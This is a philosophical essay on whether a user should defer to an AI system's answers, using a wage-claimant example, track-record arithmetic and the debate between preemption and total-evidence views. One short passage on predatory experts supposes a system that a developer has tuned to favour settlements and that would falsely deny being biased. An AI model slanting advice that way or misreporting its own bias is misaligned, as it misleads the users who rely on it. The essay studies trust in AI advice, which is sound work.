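Zagzebski defends deferring to others about what to believe, addressing readers who prize autonomy, and she starts from the trust each person has in herself. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) explains that a person can't show that her memory, senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them before she has any argument that they deserve it. Zagzebski considers this trust rational and inescapable. It also comes before reasons, because *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines a reason as whatever a conscientiously self-reflective person sees as indicating that a belief is true. On this definition, the claimant's pay records give her a reason to think the $40,000 offer is low only because she trusts herself to read them.

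Zagzebski thinks that if we trust our own faculties, we must, to be consistent, extend some trust to other people's, because theirs are similar. Another person's belief therefore always gives us a reason to believe the same thing, though perhaps a weak and easily defeated one. The reason is stronger if the other person formed the belief conscientiously. Charity Anderson objected that most people are not conscientious most of the time, so the principle commits us to very little. Zagzebski concedes that the principle is weak, but she thinks it still matters whether we trust others by default or require them to prove themselves trustworthy first.

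Some of these other people are more likely to get the truth than she is. Zagzebski's preemption thesis extends Raz's from directives to beliefs, so that what an authority believes replaces a person's own reasons on the question. This is justified if the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. It is also justified if she judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own later reflection. Zagzebski includes the second condition because people can't compare their beliefs with the truth directly and can only see whether they hold up as they learn more. The claimant will probably never find out what a court would have awarded her, but she can ask whether she expects to accept the system's forecast a year from now, after talking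 to lawyers and to former colleagues who sued.

Zagzebski concludes that governing oneself conscientiously requires believing on authority. Her answer to the surrender argument differs from that of Raz, who denied that a rational person always acts on the balance of reasons as she sees it. For Zagzebski, a conscientious judgment can never go against the balance of one's reasons, because one's reasons are whatever one conscientiously takes to indicate the truth. A claimant who conscientiously judges that the system knows better, and believes what it says, is following her own view of her reasons. Much of this argument depends on how Zagzebski defines reasons. A critic who thinks that pay records are evidence whether or not anyone treats them as such will say that the claimant has left evidence out. Zagzebski explains the omission by distinguishing trust, a first-person reason that a person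 has only from her own point of view, from evidence, a third-person reason that anyone could use. She holds that the two kinds of reason can't be added together.

The step from trusting oneself to trusting others is hard to extend to AI systems because it relies on other people being like oneself, but the conditions for authority don't require that likeness. Zagzebski says that a GPS system can be authoritative for her, since a source can be better placed than she is before it tells her anything. A review of *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that she includes thermometers too. An AI system could therefore qualify as an authority without resembling its user, but only if the user is conscientious in judging that it is more likely to be right.

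### Trust as a reason to drop precautions

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that authority over belief is preemptive but thinks she never argued for it. He looks for an argument in how people criticise each other. If we tell a layperson to take a scientist's word on a question, we can't also blame her for failing to weigh all the evidence she had. Keren imagines Trevor, who says "Trust me" and then tells us something. If we believe him without looking at other evidence, he can't complain that we should have looked, because that would withdraw his invitation to trust him. Esther instead gives us very good evidence for the same thing and expects us to see that she is doing so. She can consistently say that we reached the right conclusion but should have considered everything else first.

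Keren draws a general point about trust from this. A parent who installs cameras all over the house doesn't trust the babysitter, because trusting her means seeing her trustworthiness as a reason not to take such precautions. Weighing other evidence "just in case" is a similar precaution when deciding what to believe, so a person who trusts a speaker to tell the truth has a reason not to weigh that evidence. This is a preemptive reason, meaning a reason against acting on certain other reasons. By Keren's standard, if the claimant puts the same question to a second AI system in case the first is wrong, she may be acting sensibly, but she is relying on the first system without fully trusting it.

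Keren argues that authority demands more than trust does. A physician may responsibly let a patient's report of last night's symptoms settle the matter, but she may also responsibly weigh it against the test results. A layperson who has an authority's word, however, would be irresponsible to decide by weighing the evidence herself. Keren therefore describes epistemic authority as a power to create a duty to believe. Others doubt that there is such a duty, and Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties towards experts would remain if preemption were false. The claimant needs only permission, not a duty, to let the system's answer replace her own assessment.

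Keren also says that an expert can pass on good reasons to believe something but can't create them, as a legislature can create a reason to drive on the left. If she has no good reason for her opinion, the reason that her listeners get from it is misleading. Listeners must therefore be justified in thinking that she has good reasons, and it isn't enough for her to be the better of two poor judges. Keren imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to get a certain question wrong, and Sue, a college sophomore who is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al does better by copying Sue, but he still isn't justified in believing what she says. Zagzebski noticed the problem, but Keren complains that she didn't say what further condition would solve it.

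### Evidence that no longer counts

In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) tentatively concludes that there are no preemptive reasons for belief. Raz's preemptive reasons are second-order reasons, which are reasons for or against acting for a reason. McMyler argues that there can be such reasons because acting for a reason is itself something a person does. But a reason for belief bears on whether some proposition is true, as the claimant's records bear on whether her employer underpaid her. "Believing this because of the records" isn't a proposition, so nothing could count as evidence for or against it. She might have a practical reason to lock the records in a drawer so that they stop influencing her, but that would be a reason for action rather than belief.

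Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption and avoid this difficulty by explaining it as a kind of defeat, a notion epistemologists already use. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are reasons to believe the opposite, and these have to outweigh the original evidence. Others, called undercutting defeaters, show that the evidence doesn't properly support the belief. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. The colleague hasn't said that the widgets are another colour, but Fred can no longer use their appearance as evidence that they are red. Looking again won't help him, however vivid the red.

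Constantin and Grundmann think that an expert's opinion makes a layperson's own evidence redundant. Grundmann describes Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or not simultaneous. All her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but she can work out that Einstein has had the same experience, knows much more besides, and reasons about physics far better than she does. His conclusion therefore already takes her evidence into account, and does so better than hers would. If she added her experience to his verdict, she would be counting it twice or giving it a weight that he, with his better judgment, did not give it.

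Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, sets out the argument using degrees of confidence, which make it easiest to see. Suppose the AI system reads a letter from the claimant's manager and estimates her chance of winning at 30 percent. She finds the letter persuasive, gives it some weight of her own, and moves to 40 percent. But she has reason to think that 30 percent reflects the evidence, including the letter, more accurately than any figure she could produce. She has therefore irrationally adopted a number she has reason to consider less accurate. Any further weight she gave the letter would move her away from 30 percent, so she can avoid this only by giving it none.

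This version of preemption passes McMyler's test, because there can be evidence for the proposition that "my reading of this letter is a poor guide to what a court would do." It passes by giving up a central part of Raz's account, in which excluded reasons keep their force and a person merely refrains from acting on them. Grundmann says that preempted evidence has no weight at all, which in Adams's terms is undercutting, not exclusion. McMyler may therefore be right that belief has no exact counterpart to Raz's exclusionary reasons, but the claimant can still have good grounds to stop relying on her own evidence.

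She may still find the letter persuasive. Zagzebski reports that Trent Dougherty doubts whether anyone can set evidence aside this way, and agrees that the psychology deserves study. Grundmann answers a related worry by saying that the replacement is purely normative, meaning that a person shouldn't use her old reasons to decide what is true. Those reasons stay in her mind and can still make the expert's view feel wrong, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has explained it.

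Grundmann says the argument fails if the layperson has reason to believe that she has evidence the expert hasn't considered, that the expert's opinion rests on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. The claimant forgot to upload the manager's message, so the system hasn't considered it, and it still counts as evidence. If two good lawyers reading the same file might reasonably say 30 and 45 percent, a figure of 40 may also be rational.

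Grundmann also defines an expert's domain by methods rather than subject matter. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but she is no better at seeing it once it appears. Likewise, an AI system may know more than the claimant about how courts treat unpaid overtime, but it has no better method than her memory for establishing whether she worked on a particular Saturday. If its answer assumes that she didn't, that doesn't undercut her memory as a reason to believe she did.

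A user's limited evidence about the system is a greater restriction than these conditions. Sara's argument depends on her having good grounds for thinking that Einstein has already considered what she knows and has weighed it well. Grundmann admits that someone with only second-hand or third-hand evidence of a person's expertise gets at best a partial defeater, which reduces the weight of her own evidence without removing it. Many people who consult an AI system about a lawsuit are probably in this position. They know that the system has the letter they uploaded, and perhaps that people speak well of the system, but they know less about how well it weighs such letters.

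### AI Preemptionism and the track record

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI Preemptionism. It holds that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial epistemic authority, in a given domain and at a given time, as a preemptive reason for believing a proposition, one that replaces the user's own reasons for or against it rather than being added to them. The view applies only to systems that are authorities and that users recognise as authorities, so it does not recommend believing whatever a chatbot produces. Lange rejects it in favour of weighing the output alongside other reasons, but first presents the case for it at full strength. Some systems in narrow fields don't tire, give reproducible answers and improve faster than any human expert. Lange adds that they work without social or economic pressures, which is more doubtful, since the companies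 that train them face such pressures.

The main argument for the view is about track records. Raz devised it for a person deciding whether to sell shares on the advice of a financial expert, and Zagzebski carried it over to belief. Suppose the claimant has a hundred yes-or-no questions about employment law. The system would answer 90 of them correctly, and she would answer 70 correctly by herself. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she does no better or worse on the questions the system gets wrong than on the others. The hundred questions then divide like this:

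| | Claimant right | Claimant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She and the system disagree on 34 questions. The system is right on 27 of these, or 79 percent, and she is right on the other 7. If she always follows it, she gets 90 right. Suppose she wants to keep some independence and sticks to her own answer in a random half of the disagreements. She still gets the 63 that both get right. She can also expect 13.5 right answers from the 17 disagreements where she follows the system and 3.5 from the 17 where she overrides it, for a total of 80. This is 10 more than she would get alone, but always following the system would have gained her 20.

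More generally, if she overrides the system in a fraction *f* of their disagreements, without any sign of who is right, she can expect 90 − 20*f* right answers. The 20 is the gap between their scores, so this result holds even if their errors are not independent. The pattern of errors does affect how often they disagree. If she is never right where the system is wrong, they disagree on 20 questions, and the system is right on all of them. If she is always right where it is wrong, they disagree on 40, and the system is right on 30 of them.

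As with the hundred settlement offers, she can do better than the system only if her certainty is a good sign of when the system is wrong. Hexsel, drawing on Grundmann, points out that laypeople are quite often certain of false things, and that their certainty may come from not knowing the field. Someone who doesn't know that a contract clause is unenforceable may feel very sure about what it entitles her to.

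The calculation is a strong argument for giving the system's answers, but a weaker one for ignoring one's own opinion. If their errors are independent, the system is right on 63 of the 66 questions where the claimant agrees with it, or 95 percent, and on 79 percent of those where she disagrees. If she discards her own opinion, she will be 90 percent confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they don't. A person who weighed the two opinions correctly would give the same hundred answers as a person who always deferred, because 79 percent is still far above half, but she would know which answers to be less sure of.

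Constantin and Grundmann's argument assumes a different situation, in which the system has already made the best use of everything the claimant's opinion is based on. Her agreement then gives her no further evidence that the answer is right. With the same two records, she and the system would disagree on 25 questions instead of 34, and it would be right 90 percent of the time whether she agreed or not, so she would lose nothing by dropping her own opinion. The track record alone can therefore show that she should adopt the system's answer, but whether she may also forget that she disagreed depends on whether the system has already made the best use of what she knows.

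### Suspending judgment

Keren accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. The owner of the shares can only sell or not sell, and failing to decide is the same as not selling. A person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If she does so in some cases where she and the expert disagree, she can make fewer mistakes than the expert.

In the example, if the claimant suspends judgment on all 34 disagreements, she ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, whereas full deference would have given her 90 true and 10 false. Giving up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones is worthwhile only if a false belief is almost four times as bad as a true one is good. A false belief probably isn't that bad on a question of idle curiosity, but it may well be if she plans to accuse her former manager of fraud based on the answer.

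Zagzebski replies that the authority also has three options, one of which is to say that the matter is inconclusive. A person who withholds judgment whenever the authority does will still have the better record. She adds that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold judgment more often. For the first reply to work, the AI system must be good at identifying questions it can't answer reliably, and the user must have told it what she thinks and why. When their errors are independent, her disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong, and the system can't take it into account if she hasn't mentioned it.

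The claimant still has to decide on Friday whether to sign, even if she suspends judgment about whether she would win. If the system is right about such choices more often than she is, she does better on average by following it, provided that the two possible mistakes would be about equally bad for her. Keren notes that Raz's argument needs an assumption of this kind. That assumption could easily be false here, since a claimant who wrongly refuses may end up with nothing, while one who wrongly accepts has at least $40,000.

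### Authority or only reliability

AI Preemptionism applies only to artificial epistemic authorities, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist. Lange adopts the definition in Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022). Someone is an authority for another person if that person correctly believes that she is able and prepared to help with some epistemic goal, and if she is able to help because she is in a substantially better position on the matter. Jäger says that we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80 percent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. A gap between 90 and 70 percent would presumably be large enough. The relation is specific to a domain, a time and a goal, such as knowledge or understanding. The time matters more for AI systems than for physicians, because a developer can replace a model overnight, and the good track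 record may be that of the previous model.

It is less clear whether an AI system can be "prepared" to help anyone. Jäger thinks the authority of instruments and theories is arguably less fundamental than that of the people who produce them. On Rico Hauswald's functional account, as Lange describes it, a source counts as an authority because it is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, whether or not it has beliefs. Hauswald (2025) considers the objection that an authority must know or understand much more than a novice, and that language models neither know nor understand anything. Hauswald responds by revising the standard conception of authority so that it can include them. Lange similarly argues that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so accounts that require beliefs must be wrong. That argument will persuade only people who already think the systems are authorities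 and not just useful tools. Accepting them as authorities also doesn't settle how to respond to them, since Jäger lists Hauswald among the critics of preemptionism.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that accuracy makes an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by the knower's intellectual abilities. In their view, expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and abilities that they don't display. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would be owed to this hybrid. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine (IBME) in Zurich, the paper allows AI systems a weak authority of their own in certain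 contexts, so its position is closer to Hauswald's than it first appears.

The hybrid fits a lawyer who uses an AI system to prepare a case and knows what to do with its output. It doesn't obviously fit the claimant. If she has too little legal knowledge to make the system part of her own expertise, then on this view no expert is involved, however accurate the answer. The claim about missing abilities also concerns the systems of 2024, which the paper describes chiefly as accurate predictors, and it may hold less well for later ones. The claim about understanding is harder to test. Jäger's definition suggests that its importance depends on the claimant's goal, because a source can be an authority for one goal and not for another. An adviser without understanding may be a poor teacher if she wants to understand employment law, but if she wants to know whether a deadline has passed, it is hard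 to see why the adviser's understanding should matter once its accuracy is known.

The track-record argument compares two rates of success. It doesn't depend on understanding, belief or authority, and it would work equally well for a thermometer. Deciding what to believe, however, takes more than a comparison. Suppose the system were right 55 percent of the time and the claimant 51 percent. Following it would still be her best policy for answering yes-or-no questions, and if she had to act, she would have a reason to act on its answer. But, like Al copying Sue, she shouldn't believe that answer.

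Constantin and Grundmann's argument also requires the adviser to have taken the person's own evidence into account. Einstein's verdict undercuts Sara's evidence because he has done this. A thermometer may be more reliable than a person's sense of the temperature, but its reading doesn't take into account how cold she feels, so it can only outweigh the feeling or show that the feeling is a poor guide. An AI system that has read the claimant's letters and discussed them in its answer looks more like Einstein than a thermometer in this respect. But the person relying on its forecast needs to know whether the letters affected the forecast in the way the discussion suggests. That question can be settled without deciding whether the system understands anything.

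McMyler thinks reliability alone isn't enough for authority. On Raz's account, authority is a power that someone exercises through an intentional act, such as giving an order. A gardener who copies his neighbour's methods because she knows better isn't obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. A driver who takes the exit his GPS indicates may well set his own reasons aside, but he isn't obeying the GPS either. McMyler suggests that genuine authority involves responsibility. Zagzebski describes a speaker who tells someone something as asking for trust and, in return, taking on part of the burden of making sure the belief is formed carefully, which an instrument can't do.

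If AI systems are instruments in this sense, part of the worry about surrender weakens. McMyler traces that worry to the idea of freely submitting to another agent's will, and a claimant who relies on an instrument submits to nobody. The case for adopting the system's answer is unaffected, since it rested on accuracy. But she does give up a speaker's assurance. If her lawyer had told her that she would probably lose, the lawyer would have taken on part of the responsibility for her believing it, whereas she alone is responsible for believing the same forecast from the system.

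## The case for weighing an AI's answer with your own reasons

Someone can take an AI system's answer very seriously without letting it replace her own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should treat an authority's verdict as a weighty reason and combine it with everything else she knows about the question. A claimant who holds this view may still accept the $40,000 because the system recommends it. But her pay records and her manager's letter still count, and enough such evidence could lead her to refuse.

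### Experts as advisers

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that people should treat experts as advisers and never as authorities whose word makes other reasons irrelevant. One of her models is the expert witness. Both sides in a trial may call one, and jurors don't have to believe either witness. The court needs jurors largely because an expert's word doesn't settle the matter.

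Lackey also expects advisers to explain themselves. She imagines Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda is relying entirely on a competent colleague, who had no time to give her the test results. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as his doctor, because she can't answer his questions about it. On the authority model, Matilda could simply answer "because I said so" when he asks why she believes he has cancer.

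This view seems to require that a person have reasons of her own to weigh, and a novice may have none. Lackey replies that a novice can have plenty of evidence about the expert even if she has none about the question. The expert's word may then carry so much weight that it practically guarantees what she will believe. So a person who weighs advice with her own reasons may still follow a good adviser every time.

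Lackey makes the same point about some experiments that Zagzebski cites in favour of preemption. A green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one the rest of the time. Rats learn to always predict green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to predict green only 75 percent of the time, which would make them right on 62.5 percent of the flashes. But Lackey points out that people could do as well as the rats if they gave the evidence for green enough weight to decide every prediction, without discarding any other evidence.

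### Outrageous answers

Lackey's main complaint about preemption is that it leaves people defenceless against absurd or vile claims. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, nothing she has learned about men and women counts against his claim. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can defeat the belief that the speaker is an authority, as it would if a physician prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey objects that the prescription is outrageous only in light of other things the patient knows, so a patient who rejects it on that ground is weighing the physician's word against her own reasons.

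Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because once an expert's verdict has displaced a layperson's evidence, that evidence can't be used to overturn the verdict. He argues instead that an expert's word displaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's field. A layperson can still use logic, the meanings of words, knowledge from other fields, and what she knows about other experts' opinions. The patient has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, which suggests that most physicians would reject the prescription. Or suppose five friends share a bill of 242 euros, and the best at arithmetic says that each owes 450. The others can reject this without doing the division, because a share can't be larger than the total.

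Grundmann admits that these resources are sometimes unavailable. If the patient lives in an isolated community and has no other source of medical opinion, he should believe that he ought to take the pills. A member of an isolated congregation should likewise believe the pastor. Grundmann accepts both results because he thinks rational beliefs are sometimes false.

He also doubts that laypeople can rely on a strong impression that an expert's claim is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching raises her chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in studies about 85 percent of people don't switch, because the two doors seem equally good to them. If people rejected every expert opinion that struck them as obviously false, they would reject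 the correct advice to switch.

Lackey raises an objection about irrational communities. A person raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that she will do best by believing what her elders believe, and by Zagzebski's conditions her beliefs would then be rational. Jäger replies that this objection works only against accounts on which someone becomes an authority because others judge him to be one. If an authority must actually be better placed to know, the elders don't qualify. He concedes that this doesn't help people who have already picked the wrong authorities. Weighing may not help them much either, since nearly all their evidence comes from the same elders.

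### Predatory experts

Lackey added a harder case in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). Her chief example is Larry Nassar, the long-time doctor of the US women's national gymnastics team, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women under cover of medical treatment. Hexsel sets out the argument as follows. Whether a procedure is standard practice is a medical question. If a doctor's word on medical questions replaces his patient's own reasons, she must believe him when he says a procedure is standard, and therefore also believe that he isn't assaulting her, so any view with that consequence is unacceptable.

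Jäger (2024) argues in *False Authorities* that a predatory expert is not an authority for his victims, because an authority must reliably use his abilities to help people reach the truth. Nassar had the abilities but used his position to deceive his patients. This is a reasonable classification, but a patient can't apply it until she has discovered the deception.

Hexsel's own reply is more useful to the patient. She can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her, so his assurance is no evidence that he isn't. Preemption permits this reasoning because it takes no medical knowledge. The same reasoning applies to an AI system's assurances about itself. If the claimant suspects that the developer has tuned the system to favour settlements, she learns little by asking it whether it is biased, because a biased system would probably also answer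 no.

In both cases the person needs some reason to become suspicious. The patient may become suspicious only because the doctor's actions don't match his words. Lackey could fairly reply that noticing this mismatch already involves weighing the doctor's word against other evidence.

### When the system agrees with you

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks preemption gives especially odd results when the adviser and the layperson agree. Suppose the claimant has worked out from her records that her employer underpaid her, and the system reaches the same conclusion, perhaps for the same reasons. Under preemption, she should stop relying on her own good reasons and believe the conclusion only because the system reached it.

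Katherine Dormandy argues that this would leave the claimant's belief unjustified. Philosophers call a belief doxastically justified only if the person holds it because of her good reasons, rather than merely having them. Someone who preempts still has her own reasons but no longer bases her belief on them. On Dormandy's alternative, the proper-basing view, a person bases her belief on both the authority's word and her other reasons. A preemptionist can reply that the claimant's belief still rests on a good reason, the system's verdict, and that she leaves out her other reasons because using them would add nothing or make her less accurate.

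Dormandy also has an argument from probability, which Jäger reports. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes some proposition *p*, and let *r* be another reason for *p*. The two reasons are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely. Dormandy concludes that *p* is more probable given both reasons than given the authority's word alone:

P(*p* | *a* and *r*) > P(*p* | *a*)

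This is often true, but it doesn't follow from those conditions. If the system has read the claimant's records and drawn exactly the right conclusion from them, the two probabilities are equal, because its verdict already reflects everything the records show.

Preemptionists say that someone who adds the records to the system's answer counts them twice, because the answer already reflects them. Jäger replies that "the system believes this partly because of the records" is a different reason from the records themselves. That is correct, but a letter and its photocopy are also different documents, and having both doesn't make the contents more credible.

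Grundmann also replies that a layperson who agrees with an expert may have reached the right answer by luck or poor reasoning, so she is always safer relying on the expert. This is a good reason to give the expert's word most of the weight, but it doesn't show that the layperson's agreement is worthless as evidence. Even a mediocre judge's agreement is some evidence if she reached her answer independently.

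### Understanding and open-mindedness

Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and proposes a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people see how their own considerations fit together, which matter most and what they have missed, though she may not have an answer to pass on. Most teachers similarly want a pupil to see where he went wrong, and he won't see it if he simply swaps his reasons for the teacher's opinion. The claimant would be using the system in this way if she asked which of her documents a judge would care about and why.

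Grundmann replies that the layperson can believe the expert first and seek understanding afterward. She works through the reasons as an exercise, to see whether they would have led her to the same answer. If they regularly do, she has become an expert herself and may rely on her own judgment. Students use the answers at the back of a textbook in much the same way. However, preemption does not require anyone to do the exercise, and someone who has already accepted an answer may see little point in it.

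Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, asks how an intellectually virtuous person would respond to people who know better. She argues that preemption makes a person closed-minded toward herself and is closer to a vice than a virtue. A preemptionist can reply that the claimant shows humility when she distrusts her own estimate of a lawsuit. The charge seems more serious against someone who defers about everything, because she never finds out what she is good at.

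Wright also argues that if an authority's belief replaces other people's reasons, the authority could apparently use it to dismiss everything that others tell her. Jäger answers that she could at most dismiss the reasons of people less well placed than she is. He thinks even this goes too far in philosophy, politics and religion, where a beginner's question may expose a gap in the expert's thinking. An AI system that advises the claimant would also go too far if it dismissed her reasons, because she has information about her own job that it lacks.

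In some circumstances, Wright allows preemption, which means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey answers that neither preemption nor adding an authority's reasons to one's own is a good general policy, even when limited to cases of agreement or disagreement.

### Whether the objections grow stronger for AI

Lange argues that three of the standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI systems than for human experts. First, any expert may have overlooked something the layperson knows, but an AI system's impressive record encourages users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. Second, people can become trapped in bad intellectual company, and AI systems can shape what they read without their noticing. Lange adds that these systems don't show the hesitation or doubt that often reveals when a human expert is out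 of her depth. Third, preemption removes a person's own reasons, and an opaque system doesn't replace them with others. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI diagnosis may not know which features the system relied on.

The third objection, and the second objection's point about missing warning signs, apply better to a program that classifies scans than to the system that advised the claimant. That system gave her reasons at length, and such systems often express uncertainty. The reasons may not be what produced its answer, but she can examine them.

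The first objection seems right about AI advice in general. Sara could assume that Einstein had considered her evidence about simultaneity because he had the same everyday experience as she did. But an AI system has only what the claimant has typed or uploaded about her job. So on personal matters, the claimant should assume that the system lacks whatever she hasn't told it.

Lange's own rule is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations. Grundmann's version of preemption already allows for something like each of these exceptions.

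| Lange's grounds for withholding | How this might arise for the claimant | What Grundmann allows |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The developer tested the system on federal law, but her claim depends on a city ordinance | An expert's word displaces other reasons only within her field |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | The system has twice given her the wrong filing deadline | Independent signs of error or bribery still count |
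| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | An employment lawyer tells her to refuse | Other experts' opinions still count |
| The user has evidence the system probably didn't consider | She forgot to upload a message from her manager | An expert's word doesn't displace evidence the expert lacks |

Lange claims several advantages for this approach. People who must watch for these situations stay engaged and are less likely to lose their skills. The approach also gives them a reason to keep humans in control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. The rule explains why it can be rational to distrust a system that hasn't proved reliable. In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems met the standard for deference, though some medical imaging systems came close.

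The rule looks very much like preemption with exceptions. Lange defines the total evidence view as integrating the system's output with one's own reasons, but when none of the four situations arises, the rule is to defer. Under the definition, the claimant should still give some weight of her own to the letter that the system has read and discounted, but under the rule she should accept the system's answer.

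Lackey makes the opposite accusation, that preemptionists are describing weighing if they tell people to always follow an authority except when there is strong evidence that he isn't an authority on the matter. She also proposes policies she thinks would work better than unconditional deference, such as following the authority except when one knows he is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople can rarely know this, partly because the expert's disagreement is itself a reason to doubt that they know it.

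Both accusations have some merit. Preemptionists need exceptions to handle bad advice, while people who weigh an AI's answer with their own reasons need something close to full deference when they can't assess the advice. The two views still differ on how confident a person should be.

### How confident to be

In the earlier example of the hundred questions, the system gets 90 right, the claimant gets 70 right and their errors are independent. Weighing and replacing lead her to the same answers, but with different confidence. If she weighs, she is 95 percent confident when she and the system agree and 79 percent when they disagree, while if she replaces, she is 90 percent confident throughout. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, she can calculate the first two figures from the odds that each is right, which are 9 to 1 for the system and 7 to 3 for her. She multiplies the system's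 odds by her own when they agree and divides them by her own when they disagree.

This difference in confidence matters if she can do something besides accept the answer. The 34 questions on which she and the system disagree include 7 of its 10 errors. If an infallible lawyer checked those 34 answers, she would end up with 97 right. If she had discarded her own opinion and had to choose 34 answers for the lawyer to check at random, she could expect about 93.

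These figures assume that her errors are independent of the system's. The errors may not be independent if, for example, she formed her opinion by reading the same websites that the developer used to train the system. The table shows what happens as she shares more of the system's ten errors, while each one's overall accuracy stays the same.

| System's errors that she shares, out of 10 | Chance the system is right when they agree | Chance it is right when they disagree |
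|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 5 | 93% | 83% |
| 7.5 on average | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 100% |

In the fourth row, her opinion is no evidence of whether the system is right, so weighing and replacing give the same result. Constantin and Grundmann have this situation in mind, where the system has already made the best use of her evidence. In the last row, the system is less likely to be right when they agree than when they disagree. If she assumed there that her errors were independent of the system's, she would be 95 percent confident when they agreed. The true figure is 88, so she would have done better to stay at 90. Weighing therefore makes her confidence more accurate only if she has a rough idea of how much her errors overlap with the system's, and she won't have one if she read its answer before forming her own.

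Weighing also helps when two authorities conflict, which Lackey thinks preemption can't handle. Suppose a second system, also right 90 percent of the time, contradicts the first. Their answers cancel out, leaving even odds. The claimant's own opinion can then break the tie, and she will be right 70 percent of the time if her errors are independent of theirs. If both systems had displaced her reasons, she would have no basis for choosing between them. A preemptionist could avoid this problem by saying that neither system displaces her reasons once they conflict, but that would add another exception to the view.

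### When the user knows something the system doesn't

Private information can change which answers a person should give, as well as how confident she should be. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 questions right and she gets 70. On 10 of those questions, she knows something relevant that the system doesn't, and she is right 85 percent of the time while the system is right half the time. On the other 90, the system must then get 85 right, or about 94 percent, and she must get 61.5 right, or about 68 percent.

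If she always follows the system, she gets 85 + 5 = 90 right. If she goes by her own answer on those ten questions and follows the system on the rest, she can expect 85 + 8.5 = 93.5. Preemptionists can recommend this too, since Grundmann exempts evidence the expert lacks. She might do better still by telling the system what she knows. If it could then answer those ten as accurately as the others, she would get about 94.4 right by following it. Overriding the system is therefore most useful when she can't put what she knows into words or has a good reason not to disclose it.

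To get this benefit, she has to recognise the ten questions. Each time she mistakes an ordinary question for one of them and goes by her own answer, she loses about 0.26 of a right answer on average, the difference between the system's 94 percent and her 68 percent. If she recognises *n* of the real exceptions and wrongly adds *m* ordinary questions, she can expect to get this many right:

90 + 0.35*n* − 0.26*m*

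If she identifies all ten real exceptions and makes no mistakes, she gets 93.5 of the 100 questions right on average. The gain disappears once she wrongly treats about 13 ordinary questions as exceptions too. If she wrongly includes 30, she gets fewer than 86 right, which is worse than if she had never overruled the system. Assuming independent errors, she and the system would agree on about two thirds of the 13 ordinary questions anyway, so wrongly reversing the system's answer four or five times would erase the gain.

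She comes out ahead only if more than about 43 percent of the questions on which she trusts herself are real exceptions. Grundmann gives a reason to doubt that most laypeople would manage this. He cites studies by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that people who lack competence in a field are also poor at noticing this. Such people will tend to see exceptions wherever an expert contradicts them. But the claimant doesn't need legal expertise to notice that she never uploaded her manager's message. People are probably much better at recognising that a system lacks a particular document than that it has misjudged one it has read. The choice between weighing and replacing therefore depends mostly on how well a user can tell real exceptions from mere disagreements.

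## Whether a user can tell when an AI deserves deference

People need some idea of how good an adviser is before they can sensibly follow it or decide how much weight to give it. Raz's theory includes this requirement as the knowability condition, under which an authority is legitimate for a person only if she can form a reliable belief that it is. If she can't, her belief in its authority is "haphazard", and any benefit she gets from following it is luck. Raz required only as much inquiry as the matter deserves, so the claimant should look harder into an AI system before accepting $40,000 on its word than before accepting its choice of restaurant.

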